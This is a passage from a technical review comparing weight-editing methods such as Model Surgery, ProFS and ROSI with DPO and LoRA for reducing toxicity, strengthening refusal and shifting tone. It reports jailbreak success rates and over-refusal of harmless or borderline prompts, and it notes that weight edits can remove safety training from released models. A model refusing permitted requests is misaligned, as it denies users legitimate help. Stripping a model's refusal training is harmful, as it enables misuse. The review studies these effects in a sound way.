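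The result with the random vector shows that the direction matters. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and any fixed direction is typically about 0.016, so adding a random vector hardly changes how the selected neurons respond to toxic text. The RealToxicityPrompts score still fell by ten points, which suggests that almost any disturbance to the model would produce some of the improvement on that test.

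The choice of rows matters mostly for ToxiGen. Adding the probe to random rows preserved nearly four-fifths of the edit's improvement on RealToxicityPrompts but only about an eighth on ToxiGen. If Wang and colleagues had used only RealToxicityPrompts, random rows would have looked almost as good as contrastive decoding, and careful selection would have seemed like a minor improvement.

Subtracting the probe from the rows most aligned with it did much worse than activating silent neurons, and made no improvement on ToxiGen. Subtraction is perhaps the more natural idea, since it suppresses the neurons that respond to toxic text. It may have done worse because other neurons carry the same information, so the model can still write toxic text after some of them are suppressed. Wang and colleagues chose activation because it worked better and say they haven't fully explored the principles behind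 it.

A probe from layer 16 worked about as well as one from the last layer, though MMLU accuracy fell to 37.4, from 41.7 in the unedited model. A probe from layer 1 worked poorly. These results suggest that a toxicity direction forms somewhere in the first half of the network and remains usable after that. Leaving out the edits to the second quarter of the layers cancelled nearly all of the improvement on ToxiGen, so those edits contribute the most. Leaving out the edits to the first quarter made almost no difference, so a developer could probably skip them.

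The type of matrix also made a large difference. When Wang and colleagues edited other matrices instead of the gate, the best RealToxicityPrompts score was 26.0, for the down matrix. The attention value matrix, which determines what information a head carries between tokens, gave 30.0. The up, key and query matrices gave between 38 and 45, and the attention output matrix gave 52.5, slightly worse than no edit. These results are for one formula, designed for gate rows, so an edit that computes its change differently may work well on the down or attention output matrices.

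None of these tests measures the quality of the edited model's responses to toxic prompts. Some of the printed examples are what a developer would want. After a list of hateful sentences about Native Americans, the unedited model repeats one of them, while the edited model writes "native americans are the original people of the land". Other examples are barely coherent. After a similar list about transgender people, the edited model writes that they are "a part of the very thing they are a part of". After one about Chinese people, it writes about a ten-minute car journey to China.

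A toxicity classifier would rate all three answers as non-toxic. The tests of general ability would also miss the problem, because they use ordinary questions, where the edited neurons have little effect. Part of the fall in toxicity could therefore come from incoherence that appears only when the input is hateful. The result with random rows fits that possibility, since there is no particular reason to expect randomly chosen neurons to produce civil text. A muddled reply to abuse may be better than a hateful one for a chatbot, but a civil and relevant reply would be better still. Human raters or a judge model could score these continuations for relevance and fluency to show how often each kind occurs, and DPO's continuations should get the same check.

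### Refusal

For refusal, Wang and colleagues switched to LLaMA2-7B-Chat, which Meta had already trained to decline harmful requests. The unedited model refused 64.6% of the jailbreak prompts, a LoRA-trained version refused 73.7% and the edited model refused 77.4%. The edit raised refusal in every category of request:

| Category | Unedited | Edited | Fall in requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
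| Hate speech | 72.3% | 84.2% | 43% |
| Misinformation | 39.6% | 54.9% | 25% |
| Security threats | 73.9% | 85.9% | 46% |
| Substance abuse | 76.8% | 87.3% | 45% |
| Unlawful activities | 60.4% | 74.5% | 36% |

Refusal of misinformation requests rose by the most percentage points, but it started from the lowest rate, and the edited model still fails to refuse 45% of these requests. The edit appears to strengthen refusal most where the model was already fairly likely to refuse. The mean ability score fell from 38.5 to 37.5, with TyDi QA down 3.4 points and BBH up 1.6.

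The lead over LoRA is 3.7 points. If the test used 500 prompts and independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be 2.7 points and the lead could be due to chance. With 2,000 prompts, the standard error would be 1.4 points and the lead would be statistically significant. Wang and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the category results. They also did not run DPO on refusal, although it is well suited to preference pairs of refusals and compliant answers.

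Over-refusal is a more serious gap, especially given the probe's training data. The probe was trained only on answers to jailbreak prompts, some that complied and some that refused. Neither class included answers to harmless requests, so the probe had no examples to teach it the difference between a dangerous question and one that only sounds dangerous. Its 96% accuracy is consistent with two explanations. It could have learned to detect harmful content, in which case the edit should leave harmless requests mostly alone. It could equally have learned to detect compliance of any kind, in which case the edit would make the model more reluctant in general.

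*Steer2Edit* (2026), which turns steering directions into edits of individual model components, reports results for the same chat model that suggest the concern matters in practice. Before any edit, LLaMA2-7B-Chat refused 60.1% of about 1,000 borderline OR-Bench prompts that safety-trained models often refuse. At its highest strength, activation steering raised the model's average safety score from 49.9% to 80.1%, but over-refusal on these prompts rose to 76.0%. The paper's weight edit reached a safety score of 88.1% with over-refusal at 66.4%.

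Both methods made the model refuse more harmless prompts, but the weight edit improved safety much more for a similar rise in over-refusal. At a moderate strength, steering raised safety by 10.6 points and over-refusal by 5.7, while the weight edit raised them by 38.2 and 6.3. Those safety scores come from a different test than Model Surgery's, so they don't show how it would compare. Running its edited model on the same borderline prompts would show this. Ideally, the test would also include more ordinary harmless requests, because prompts selected for difficulty exaggerate how often users would meet a needless refusal.

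Weight edits can also reduce refusal, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, so developers who release a model's weights can't assume that other people's copies will keep its safety training.

### Tone

For tone, Wang and colleagues again used LLaMA2-7B and gave it negative messages from a dataset of emotional text. The unedited model's replies counted as positive 36.4% of the time. The edit raised this to 54.8% and lowered the mean ability score from 35.9 to 34.0. LoRA raised positive replies slightly more, to 56.8%, but lowered the mean ability score to 20.4. Its BBH score dropped from 39.0 to 13.1. LoRA also raised perplexity on WikiText from 6.10 to 18.71, while the edit raised it to 6.75.

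An edit towards negativity also worked, raising the share of negative replies from 63.7% to 77.6%, though it reduced the model's ability more than the positive edit did. This counts against the simple explanation that the positive edit worked because any disturbance of the weights makes replies less gloomy.

The positive score is hard to interpret because it counts neutral replies as successes. The choice of test messages makes it even harder, because Wang and colleagues sampled only messages that the original model had answered positively or negatively, which excluded those it tended to answer neutrally. Reporting neutral and positive replies separately would show whether the edited model had become warmer.

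The edit also looks better against LoRA, which scored poorly on ability, than against other methods. A task vector, which reuses the weight difference produced by fine-tuning, reached 52.0% positive replies with a mean ability of 33.5. The edit beat it by only 2.8 points on tone and 0.5 on ability. The tone comparison again does not include DPO, which preserved ability well in the toxicity test.

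### Baselines and cost

For the LoRA baselines, Wang and colleagues chose a point in training that improved the target property while limiting the damage. According to their training curves, the LoRA model had lost much of its general ability by the time its behaviour had changed almost as much as the edited model's. They varied only the length of training, though, so a lower learning rate, a different rank or mixing ordinary instructions into the training data might have changed the trade-off.

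On toxicity, the mislabelled Jigsaw comments also made the LoRA baseline worse. The probe was trained on the same collection and still produced a useful direction, which is an advantage of the edit. A linear classifier has to find one boundary that suits most of the examples, so a minority of wrong labels does limited harm. The comparison doesn't include LoRA trained on cleaned data, so it can't show which method is better when the labels are good. The probe could have cleaned the data by discarding comments labelled non-toxic that it rated as toxic.

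The edit needs less computation because it never calculates gradients for the language model. The model only has to process the training texts, and for some properties a few hundred are enough. The edited model runs at its original speed. How much time the edit saves is less certain. Wang and colleagues claim a 4.8-fold speed-up in their text, but their table lists 6.9 hours for training and 0.5 hours for the edit, a ratio of about 14. They give no multiple in the abstract of the version published in 2025 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, where they say the edit needs "inference-level computational resources".

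The edit does better on both figures, but neither includes all the resources a developer would need. Finding a suitable strength means generating and scoring answers at several settings, as tuning DPO or LoRA does, and could easily take longer than half an hour. The edit saves the most for someone who wants many variants of one model, because the same probe works at every strength. All the performance figures for Model Surgery come from the team that designed it, and no outside replication seems to have appeared.

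## Does removing toxic directions work as well as DPO?

Uppaal and colleagues' ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces) finds the directions along which toxic and non-toxic text differ and removes those directions from the output of the upper MLPs. On four of the five models tested, ProFS reduced toxicity more than DPO did, even though DPO was trained on four times as many pairs. DPO achieved larger reductions in a separate study with far more pairs, so ProFS may have the advantage only when data are scarce.

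### Building the projection

ProFS uses pairs of texts from a dataset introduced in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024). Each pair continues one opening twice, once in ordinary prose and once, usually, in abusive language. The edit then takes four steps at each chosen layer:

1. Run the pairs through the model and record one activation vector for each text. Subtract the non-toxic vector from the toxic one to get a difference $t_i$ for pair $i$.
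2. Average the non-toxic vectors to get a mean $\mu$, and remove from every $t_i$ its component along $\mu$. This step is called centring.
3. Stack the differences as the rows of a matrix and compute its singular value decomposition, which lists perpendicular directions in order of how much of the differences they account for. Keep the first $k$ directions, $v_1$ to $v_k$.
4. Replace the MLP's output matrix $W$ with $(I-P)W$, where $P = \sum_j v_j v_j^\top$.

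In a hypothetical two-dimensional example, the model has one toxic direction, $v = (0.8, 0.6)$. The projection is then

$$I - vv^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & -0.48 \\ -0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each column of $W$ is the vector that one neuron adds to the residual stream. A column $(5, 0)$ has a toxic component of 0.8 × 5 = 4. After the edit it becomes $(1.8, -2.4)$, whose toxic component is 0.8 × 1.8 − 0.6 × 2.4 = 0. A column $(-3, 4)$ is perpendicular to $v$, so it doesn't change. The projection also removes the component of −4 from a column $(-5, 0)$, even though an active neuron with this column would push the model away from toxic text.

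Because the projection applies to every column, no combination of neurons in an edited layer can write along $v$, though attention heads and the unedited lower layers still can. The change to each matrix has rank at most $k$. Uppaal and colleagues used cross-validation to choose the number of directions to remove, which was two for GPT-2 Medium, an OpenAI model with 355 million weights, and ten for larger models. The paper's main text and appendix give different starting layers for the edit, but the main GPT-2 result matches an edit to layers 15 to 24 out of 24.

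Uppaal and colleagues interpreted each direction by looking up the tokens it makes more likely. In layer 14 of GPT-2 Medium, the first two directions correspond to swear words and insults, while the third and fourth correspond to topics such as politics. The mean $\mu$ corresponds to commas and words such as "the" and "and".

### Why the differences should isolate toxicity

Uppaal and colleagues justify these steps with a factor model, which treats each activation as a sum of a few hidden causes:

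$$x_i^+ = a_i^+\mu + Bf_i + \tilde{B}\tilde{f}_i + u_i^+, \qquad x_i^- = a_i^-\mu + \tilde{B}\tilde{f}_i + u_i^-$$

Here $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$ are the activations for the toxic and non-toxic texts in a pair. The columns of $B$ are toxic directions, and those of $\tilde{B}$ are directions for the subject matter. The terms $f_i$ and $\tilde{f}_i$ measure how much of each is present, and the $u$ terms are noise. Subtracting the second equation from the first cancels the subject matter, and centring removes $\mu$. This leaves the toxic part plus noise, and the singular value decomposition estimates the directions that the toxic parts share.

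If there is one toxic direction and the noise is random, the bound on the estimation error is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N} + 1/\sqrt{D}$, where $N$ is the number of pairs and $D$ is the width of the residual stream. GPT-2 Medium has a width of 1,024, so this sum falls from 0.17 with 50 pairs to 0.08 with 500 and 0.06 with 1,000. The theory predicts that a few hundred pairs give most of the benefit.

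The subject matter cancels only if both texts in a pair are about the same thing, and they aren't always. In one of the printed pairs, about netball associations, the supposedly toxic text describes a sports tournament and contains no abuse. Such mismatches could explain why some of the leading directions correspond to topics.

The estimates are also much better in some layers than in others. In *Projecting Out the Malice*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) used 500 pairs to extract the leading direction from each layer of the small model Qwen3-0.6B. The directions from several layers corresponded to swear words, but those from the first and last layers corresponded to unrelated tokens such as "selected" and "Broadcasting". Their edit, GloSS, collects candidate directions from all layers, ranks them by how many of their tokens appear on a list of bad words, and removes one shared set of directions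 from the MLPs. They report that GloSS lowers toxicity more than ProFS and that both do substantially better than DPO with fewer examples. However, ranking directions by a word list favours explicit abuse over hostility expressed in ordinary words.

### The link to DPO's first step

Uppaal and colleagues describe ProFS as a denoised version of a single DPO step. Their derivation replaces the transformer with a logistic model, in which one matrix $W$ converts an activation $x$ into probabilities for the next token $y$:

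$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(e_y^\top W x)}{Z(x)}$$

The vector $e_y$ represents token $y$ at the model's output, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Before the first training step, the model and its reference copy are identical. The derivation gives a DPO gradient proportional to

$$-\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(e_{w_i}(x_i^w)^\top - e_{l_i}(x_i^l)^\top\Big),$$

where $w_i$ and $l_i$ are the preferred and rejected tokens in pair $i$, and $x_i^w$ and $x_i^l$ are the activations that precede them. (The appendix labels the preferred answer as toxic, so its signs need swapping.) Putting the factor model's activations into this formula gives a sum that contains the toxic directions in $B$, mixed with the mean, the subject matter and noise. A DPO step would therefore remove some toxic content along with other things. ProFS estimates $B$ first and tries to remove only that.

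The derivation has a gap, because the terms from $Z(x)$ cancel only if both tokens follow the same context. The two activations are then equal, so the toxic difference between them also disappears, and the gradient reduces to $(e_w - e_l)x^\top$, which contrasts two output tokens rather than two texts. The toxic directions in the derivation are also on the input side of $W$, but ProFS removes them from the output side.

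The reduced formula gives a simpler reason to expect some overlap. If the preferred token is an ordinary word and the rejected one is a swear word, the step pushes the model's output away from the swear word, much as ProFS tries to do. *MetaSteer* (2026), which treats DPO as a form of steering, cautions that the direction depends on the pair of tokens, so different examples may not share one. It also notes that for longer answers, the formula is exact only at the position where the two answers first differ.

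Uppaal and colleagues also measured the overlap in GPT-2 Medium itself. They computed DPO's first gradient for the MLP output matrices and divided the length of the part inside the toxic subspace by the length of the whole. A random matrix would give about 0.04 for two directions out of 1,024. In later layers, the measured ratio was much higher than this. It rose with the number of pairs but stayed below about 0.5, so no more than about a quarter of the gradient's squared length was inside the subspace. DPO's first step therefore overlaps with the directions ProFS removes far more than chance would produce, but most of it lies outside them.

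Full DPO training then takes many more steps and recalculates the gradient at each one. It can change attention as well as the MLPs, and it gives less weight to pairs that the model already ranks correctly. ProFS removes the chosen directions completely in a single edit. The link between the two methods helps explain why both suppress swear words, but it doesn't show that they produce equivalent models.

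### Results on five models

Uppaal and colleagues used 500 pairs for ProFS and 2,000 for DPO. They prompted each model with the challenge subset of RealToxicityPrompts and scored its continuations with Detoxify. Each cell in this table lists scores for the unedited model, DPO and ProFS, in that order. General ability is the mean accuracy on seven tests of reading, science and common sense.

| Model | Toxicity (%) | Perplexity | General ability (%) |
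|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 48.0 / 36.4 / 26.8 | 29.7 / 29.9 / 32.5 | not tested |
| Mistral-7B | 42.5 / 36.4 / 30.4 | 7.49 / 7.52 / 7.99 | 64.2 / 64.6 / 63.2 |
| Mistral-SFT 7B | 33.5 / 24.0 / 26.0 | 8.22 / 8.38 / 8.83 | 63.6 / 63.7 / 63.2 |
| OPT 6.7B | 46.5 / 45.3 / 43.5 | 14.7 / 14.4 / 13.8 | 51.6 / 51.6 / 51.8 |
| GPT-J 6B | 45.3 / 43.7 / 37.4 | 13.2 / 14.0 / 14.5 | 51.9 / 52.5 / 52.5 |

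For Mistral-7B, the published ability averages of 65.3 for DPO and 63.6 for ProFS don't match the averages of the task scores in the appendix. The table uses the averages calculated from those task scores.

On GPT-2 Medium, ProFS removed 44% of the measured toxicity and DPO removed 24%. ProFS also raised perplexity by 9%, while DPO hardly changed it. Editing layers 10 to 20 instead gave a better balance, lowering toxicity to 32.0% with a perplexity of 30.4. ProFS could therefore still remove more toxicity than this DPO model with a similar loss of fluency.

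DPO did better on Mistral-SFT, a supervised fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B. On OPT, ProFS led by 1.8 points, only slightly more than the standard deviation of 1.4 points across its three runs. DPO barely changed OPT or GPT-J, which suggests that its training was too weak. Uppaal and colleagues tuned the number of directions for ProFS but left DPO at the default settings of an earlier implementation. For the four larger models, they ran DPO with LoRA at rank 64. The study has no full-weight DPO or supervised LoRA baseline for these models.

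All these toxicity scores come from one set of prompts. The random-row test of Model Surgery showed that an edit can do well on these prompts and still barely improve results on ToxiGen, where much of the hostility contains no swear words. ProFS might have the same weakness, since its leading directions for GPT-2 correspond largely to swear words, but Uppaal and colleagues did not test it on ToxiGen.

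### How much data each method needs

ProFS needs less data than DPO to reduce toxicity. With 50 pairs, ProFS lowered GPT-2 Medium's toxicity from 48.0% to 30.6%, while DPO lowered it to 47.4%. With 500 pairs, toxicity fell to 26.8% with ProFS and 37.6% with DPO, and using 1,000 pairs changed neither score by more than 0.3 points. This fits the error bound, under which ProFS gains little beyond a few hundred pairs. With 500 pairs on one graphics processor, ProFS took 16 seconds and DPO took 187, not counting the time spent choosing the number of directions for ProFS.

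DPO appears to remove more toxicity when trained on the full dataset of 24,576 pairs than on 500 or 1,000. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), training on the full dataset reduced GPT-2 Medium's Detoxify score by 61%, from 0.545 to 0.210, and raised perplexity by about 7%. DPO therefore removed a much larger share of toxicity than ProFS did, with a similar increase in perplexity, although the unedited scores differ between the two studies, so their test conditions were not identical. On Llama-3.1-8B, DPO halved the toxicity score but roughly doubled perplexity.

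These results suggest that a developer with a few hundred pairs should try ProFS first, and that DPO may start to outperform it somewhere between 2,000 and 24,576 pairs. Nobody appears to have tested both methods on the full dataset under the same conditions.

### Why wrong labels hurt only DPO

If someone swaps the labels in a pair, the difference $t_i$ becomes $-t_i$. The singular directions depend only on the sum of the products $t_i t_i^\top$, in which the two minus signs cancel. For example, $(2, 1)$ and $(-2, -1)$ both give

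$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

DPO depends on the sign, because a swapped pair trains the model to prefer the toxic text. If a share $q$ of the labels is wrong, the correct and swapped pairs partly cancel in the first gradient, and the average signal shrinks to $1 - 2q$ of its original size. Ten per cent of wrong labels leaves 80% of the signal, and fifty per cent leaves none. Uppaal and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Medium with 500 pairs:

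| Labels swapped | Toxicity with DPO | Toxicity with ProFS |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.6% | 26.8% |
| 10% | 42.1% | 26.5% |
| 20% | 44.6% | 26.7% |
| 30% | 45.8% | 26.8% |
| 40% | 48.0% | 27.3% |
| 50% | 51.4% | 28.2% |

The proof treats the mean $\mu$ as fixed, although swapping labels changes which texts go into it. This makes little difference in practice because the toxic and non-toxic means point in almost the same direction.

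ProFS is robust to swapped labels because it relies only on the two texts in a pair differing in toxicity, not on which one is toxic. The label-swapping test therefore doesn't cover pairs in which both texts are civil, both are abusive, or the main difference is something other than toxicity. These errors add unrelated directions to the differences between texts, and the sign cancellation that protects against swapped labels would not remove them.

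### What happens without centring

When Uppaal and colleagues skipped the centring step, toxicity on GPT-2 Medium fell to 9.9%, compared with 26.8% for the normal edit, but perplexity rose from 29.7 to 94.9. Comparing the two edits on toxicity alone would therefore be misleading. Given the word "Bloody", the model without centring continued with "Sunday" and then repeated a fragment of computer code. The leading direction of the uncentred differences is almost the same as the mean $\mu$, so the edit removed the direction that the model uses for common words and punctuation.

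Editing the wrong layers also damaged the model. When layers 1 to 10 were edited, toxicity rose to 74.6% and perplexity to 38.4. Uppaal and colleagues explain that lower layers mostly process basic features of text and higher layers handle meaning, but this doesn't fully explain why toxicity rose so much.

### Preferences other than toxicity

Uppaal and colleagues also applied ProFS to HH-Golden, a dataset of preferred and rejected answers that covers both helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 wrote the preferred answers. The researchers edited Mistral-7B with 500 of these pairs and trained a DPO version on the same number. GPT-4o mini then compared each model's answers with those of the original Mistral-7B. ProFS won 78.2% of its comparisons and DPO won 74.1%.

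The methods had equal amounts of data here, so the comparison is fairer than the main toxicity test. The lead is only 4.1 points, though, and the paper doesn't report a confidence interval for it. If the test used 500 independent prompts for each method, the standard error of the difference would be 2.7 points, so the lead could be due to chance. Uppaal and colleagues found that the judge agreed with the dataset's own labels 93.2% of the time, but this was an easy test because one answer in each pair came from a much stronger model.

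It is also unclear what ProFS changed. Swapping every preferred and rejected answer would give almost the same edit, so the edit can't encode that GPT-4's answers were better. It could still help if the original model's activations lean towards the rejected answers, because removing the direction would make those activations more neutral.

The evidence on refusal is limited to win rates and examples. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that sorts requests by type of harm, the edited model beat the original in all 19 categories, with win rates from 56% for mental manipulation to 88% for cybersecurity. Uppaal and colleagues give no DPO results for these categories. In one example, the edited model refuses to explain how to use a neighbour's Wi-Fi without permission, while the original starts to list steps. In another, the edited model tells a user planning fraud that the scheme can't work, then says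 it will "probably succeed". GPT-4 preferred this answer to the original's. Win rates don't measure how often the model refuses harmful or harmless requests.

### How DPO reduces toxicity inside the model

According to *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, DPO works mainly by reducing the activity of a few neurons that write toxic content. If that were the whole explanation, switching those neurons off would imitate DPO. Yang and colleagues tested this idea on four models with activation patching, which replaces chosen activations in one model with those from another. They picked the 256 neurons whose output columns align most closely with a toxicity probe and set each one to its average activation after DPO, leaving the rest of the original model unchanged.

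This reproduced 23.9% of DPO's toxicity reduction in GPT-2 Medium, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, 3.1% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B, so most of DPO's effect came from outside the selected neurons. The selected neurons still matter far more than average ones, since 256 neurons are only 0.26% of the 98,304 in GPT-2 Medium's MLPs.

DPO hardly changed the output columns, which had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with their original versions. It changed how active the neurons were, usually by a small amount. The average shift ranged from 0.7% in Llama-3.1-8B to 16.7% in Mistral-7B. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of neurons wrote less along the toxic direction and the rest wrote more, so the reduction in toxicity was the net effect of many opposing changes.

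A neuron's toxic contribution is its activation multiplied by the toxic component of its output column. The component is negative when the column points away from the toxic direction, and the activation can be negative because the activation functions in these models let small negative values through. A neuron with a toxic component of −2 and an activation of −0.1 adds 0.2 in the toxic direction, and raising the activation to −0.05 halves this contribution. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that became less toxic into four groups, by whether the column points towards or away from the toxic direction and whether the activation was positive or negative before DPO. DPO tends to lower the activation of neurons whose columns point towards toxicity and raise it for neurons whose columns point away.

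The next table gives toxicity scores from the same study. The last column shows the results when Yang and colleagues imitated DPO without using its activations. They shifted 55% of the neurons by 1% each, down or up depending on which way each neuron's weight column pointed relative to the probe.

| Model | Unedited | DPO | 256 neurons patched | Four groups patched | 1% shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
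| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.203 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.216 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.125 |

The 1% shifts matched or beat DPO on toxicity in all four models and kept perplexity closer to the original. They did worse on another measure of text quality, the overlap between the model's words and real Wikipedia sentences. In Llama-3.1-8B, this overlap fell from 0.225 to 0.196 after the shift and to 0.221 after DPO.

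### Few neurons or few directions?

These findings are evidence against edits that change only a few neurons, but not necessarily against edits that remove a few directions. Thousands of neurons can each write a small amount along the same direction, and the 1% shifts, which were guided by a single toxicity probe, worked. On GPT-2 Medium, ProFS removes only two directions per layer, but from all 40,960 neurons in the ten edited layers.

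When Duan and colleagues switched off the 500 most toxic neurons, the toxicity score fell by only 0.08 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.04 in Qwen3-0.6B. Other neurons can still combine to write in the same direction. Unlike deleting a few columns, removing a direction from every column in a layer prevents this within that layer.

ProFS still can't reproduce everything DPO does. DPO strengthens neurons that push away from toxicity, while ProFS's projection removes the contributions of both these neurons and the toxic ones. If an abusive prompt has already introduced a toxic component through attention or the lower layers, the edited MLPs can't counteract it. This may be one reason DPO removed a larger share of toxicity when it had the full dataset, though nobody has tested this.

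Toxicity may also involve several directions that DPO treats differently. Yang and colleagues extracted three from GPT-2 Medium, corresponding roughly to strong swear words, milder insults and sexual terms. After DPO, 74.3% of neurons contributed less to at least one of these directions and more to another. ProFS can only remove a direction completely or leave it alone, and Uppaal and colleagues warn that a poor choice of directions can drastically damage the model's abilities.

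Yang and colleagues suggest that DPO's small, scattered shifts only mask toxic abilities, so a small disturbance could bring them back. Removing a direction from the weights with ProFS may not be more permanent, because it also leaves much of the model's knowledge intact. For example, the edited Mistral-7B could still explain the history of a swear word when asked. Researchers could test which change lasts longer by fine-tuning both models on the same harmless data and then measuring their toxicity again.

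## How do rank-one edits change refusal and tone?

ProFS can only remove a direction from a model's weights. Making a model refuse harmful requests more often or write in a new style requires strengthening a direction, and three published methods do this with rank-one edits. They differ in how much they strengthen the direction for a given input and in which parts of the model they change.

### Rank-One Safety Injection

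Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, introduced Rank-One Safety Injection (ROSI) to strengthen refusal in chat models. They gave each model 50 harmful and 50 harmless instructions and recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful average gave one candidate safety direction per layer. They kept the candidate that produced the most refusals of harmful validation prompts while barely changing the model's output probabilities on harmless ones.

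ROSI then changes every matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream, including the attention output and MLP down matrices:

$$W' = W + \alpha\,\hat{s}\,\bar{w}^\top$$

Here $\hat{s}$ is the safety direction scaled to length 1, $\bar{w}$ is the average of the rows of $W$, and $\alpha$ is the edit strength. For an input $h$, the edit adds $\alpha(\bar{w}\cdot h)\hat{s}$ to the output, where $\bar{w}\cdot h$ is the average entry of the original output $Wh$.

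For example, if $\alpha$ is 0.5 and a matrix outputs $(3, -1, 4, 2)$, the average entry is 2 and the edit adds $1.0\,\hat{s}$. If the matrix outputs $(-3, 1, -4, -2)$, the edit subtracts $1.0\,\hat{s}$. Abu Shairah and colleagues describe the update as a small, consistent push towards refusal. But under the formula the push can go in either direction, and its size need not depend on how harmful the request is, so the evidence that ROSI works has to come from its test results.

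The next table shows percentages before and after the edit. Harmful refusal is the share of 550 harmful instructions that the model refused, and harmless compliance is the share of 512 ordinary instructions that it followed. General ability is the mean of the published scores on six tests of knowledge, reading, common sense and truthfulness.

| Model | Harmful refusal | Harmless compliance | General ability |
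|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 98.4 → 99.8 | 99.4 → 99.0 | 51.5 → 50.9 |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 99.8 → 100.0 | 98.8 → 99.8 | 57.8 → 58.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2 → 99.1 | 99.6 → 99.6 | 66.4 → 66.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 79.5 → 92.7 | 99.2 → 95.9 | 51.4 → 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 90.4 → 99.3 | 98.6 → 91.4 | 48.6 → 47.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89.8 → 99.6 | 99.6 → 98.6 | 63.9 → 63.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.8 → 100.0 | 100.0 → 99.0 | 69.9 → 70.0 |
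| Qwen2.5-14B | 98.9 → 100.0 | 100.0 → 99.4 | 74.6 → 74.8 |
| Yi-6B | 81.3 → 99.5 | 99.6 → 97.7 | 61.8 → 63.1 |

Refusal of harmful requests rose on all nine models, though several had little room to improve. Llama-3.1-8B refused about five more requests out of 550, which could be chance. Yi-6B had the best tradeoff. The share of harmful requests it answered fell from 18.7% to 0.5%, while its failure rate on harmless instructions rose only from 0.4% to 2.3%. Qwen2.5-0.5B's refusal rate on harmful requests rose by 8.9 percentage points, but its compliance rate on harmless instructions fell by 7.2 points. It failed on about 44 of the 512 harmless instructions, up from 7, so much of its apparent gain in safety may be a general tendency to refuse.

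The harmless test was also easy. Ordinary instructions seldom resemble dangerous requests, and Abu Shairah and colleagues did not use XSTest, OR-Bench or any other set of borderline prompts. Their measure may also overstate how often the model refused harmful requests. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, judged the answers, and the paper elsewhere calls the same figure a "safe response rate". If the classifier judged only whether answers were safe, an evasive or incoherent answer could count as a refusal.

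After the edit, Qwen2.5-7B refused every direct harmful request, but 36.7% of the jailbreak prompts in the WildJailbreak collection still succeeded, down from 90.7%. On Qwen2.5-3B, the success rate fell from 93.7% to 61.5%. Abu Shairah and colleagues therefore present ROSI as a defence to use alongside others.

### What the safety direction depends on

ROSI needs very little data, but it must edit many layers for its full effect. On Qwen2.5-3B, a direction from a single pair of instructions raised the refusal rate for harmful requests from 89.8% to 99.1%, and directions from 10 to 100 pairs gave rates between 96.6% and 99.5%. Editing only the layer that supplied the direction improved refusal modestly, and refusal kept rising until the edit covered 30–40% of the layers.

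The direction also carries over between languages. Before any edit, Yi-6B refused 34.6% of harmful requests in Arabic. Editing the model with a direction from Arabic prompts raised this to 50.9%, but using one from English prompts raised it to 77.8%. The model may separate harmful from harmless requests more cleanly in English, where its refusal rate was much higher before the edit.

Abu Shairah and colleagues tested ROSI on the Dolphin models, which their developers fine-tuned to ignore safety training. With a direction measured in the usual way, the edit lowered refusal in the 3-billion-weight Qwen version from 50.0% to 33.6%. The researchers then measured the direction again while a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) told the model to refuse harmful requests. They removed the prompt after computing the new edit, and refusal rose to 86.0%. ROSI can apparently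 amplify only a distinction that the model already makes, so a developer has to bring that distinction out before measuring it.

Later training can weaken a model's refusal, and ROSI preserved more of it when applied before that training than after. When Abu Shairah and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B-Chat with LoRA on ordinary instructions, its refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 99.8% to 82.7%. Applying ROSI afterwards raised the rate only to 85.5%, while applying it before the fine-tuning kept the rate at 98.6%.

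That LoRA model was trained on general instructions rather than refusal, so it can't serve as a trained refusal baseline. According to the paper, ROSI matches the robustness of fine-tuning approaches with far fewer resources, but the paper reports no results for a model trained to refuse, whether with DPO, LoRA or ordinary fine-tuning. The results show that ROSI improves on an unedited model, but not whether training would do better.

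### Amplifying a style

To find a style direction, Xu and Sheng ran a model on 10,000 harmless instructions, once as written and once with a system prompt describing the style. The prompt for the poetic style, for example, tells the model to answer like Shakespeare, in Early Modern English. At each layer, they subtracted the activation without the system prompt from the activation with it, averaged the differences over all instructions and scaled the result to length 1.

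Each instruction appears in both conditions, so its subject matter largely cancels out, much as it does in ProFS's matched pairs. The direction therefore captures what the style prompt adds. GPT-4 chose the best layer by comparing sample outputs, but the exact criterion for style is unclear because the selection prompt printed in the paper is about refusal.

The edit adds the direction $\hat{r}$ to every matrix that writes to the residual stream:

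$$W' = W + \alpha\,\hat{r}\hat{r}^\top W$$

The product $\hat{r}^\top W h$ is the component of the matrix's output along $\hat{r}$. The edit multiplies this component by $1 + \alpha$ and leaves the rest of the output unchanged. Xu and Sheng found that the best strengths $\alpha$ were between 1.1 and 1.4. At $\alpha = 1.2$, a component of 3 becomes 6.6. If the edit is subtracted instead of added, a strength of 1 gives ProFS's projection for a single direction.

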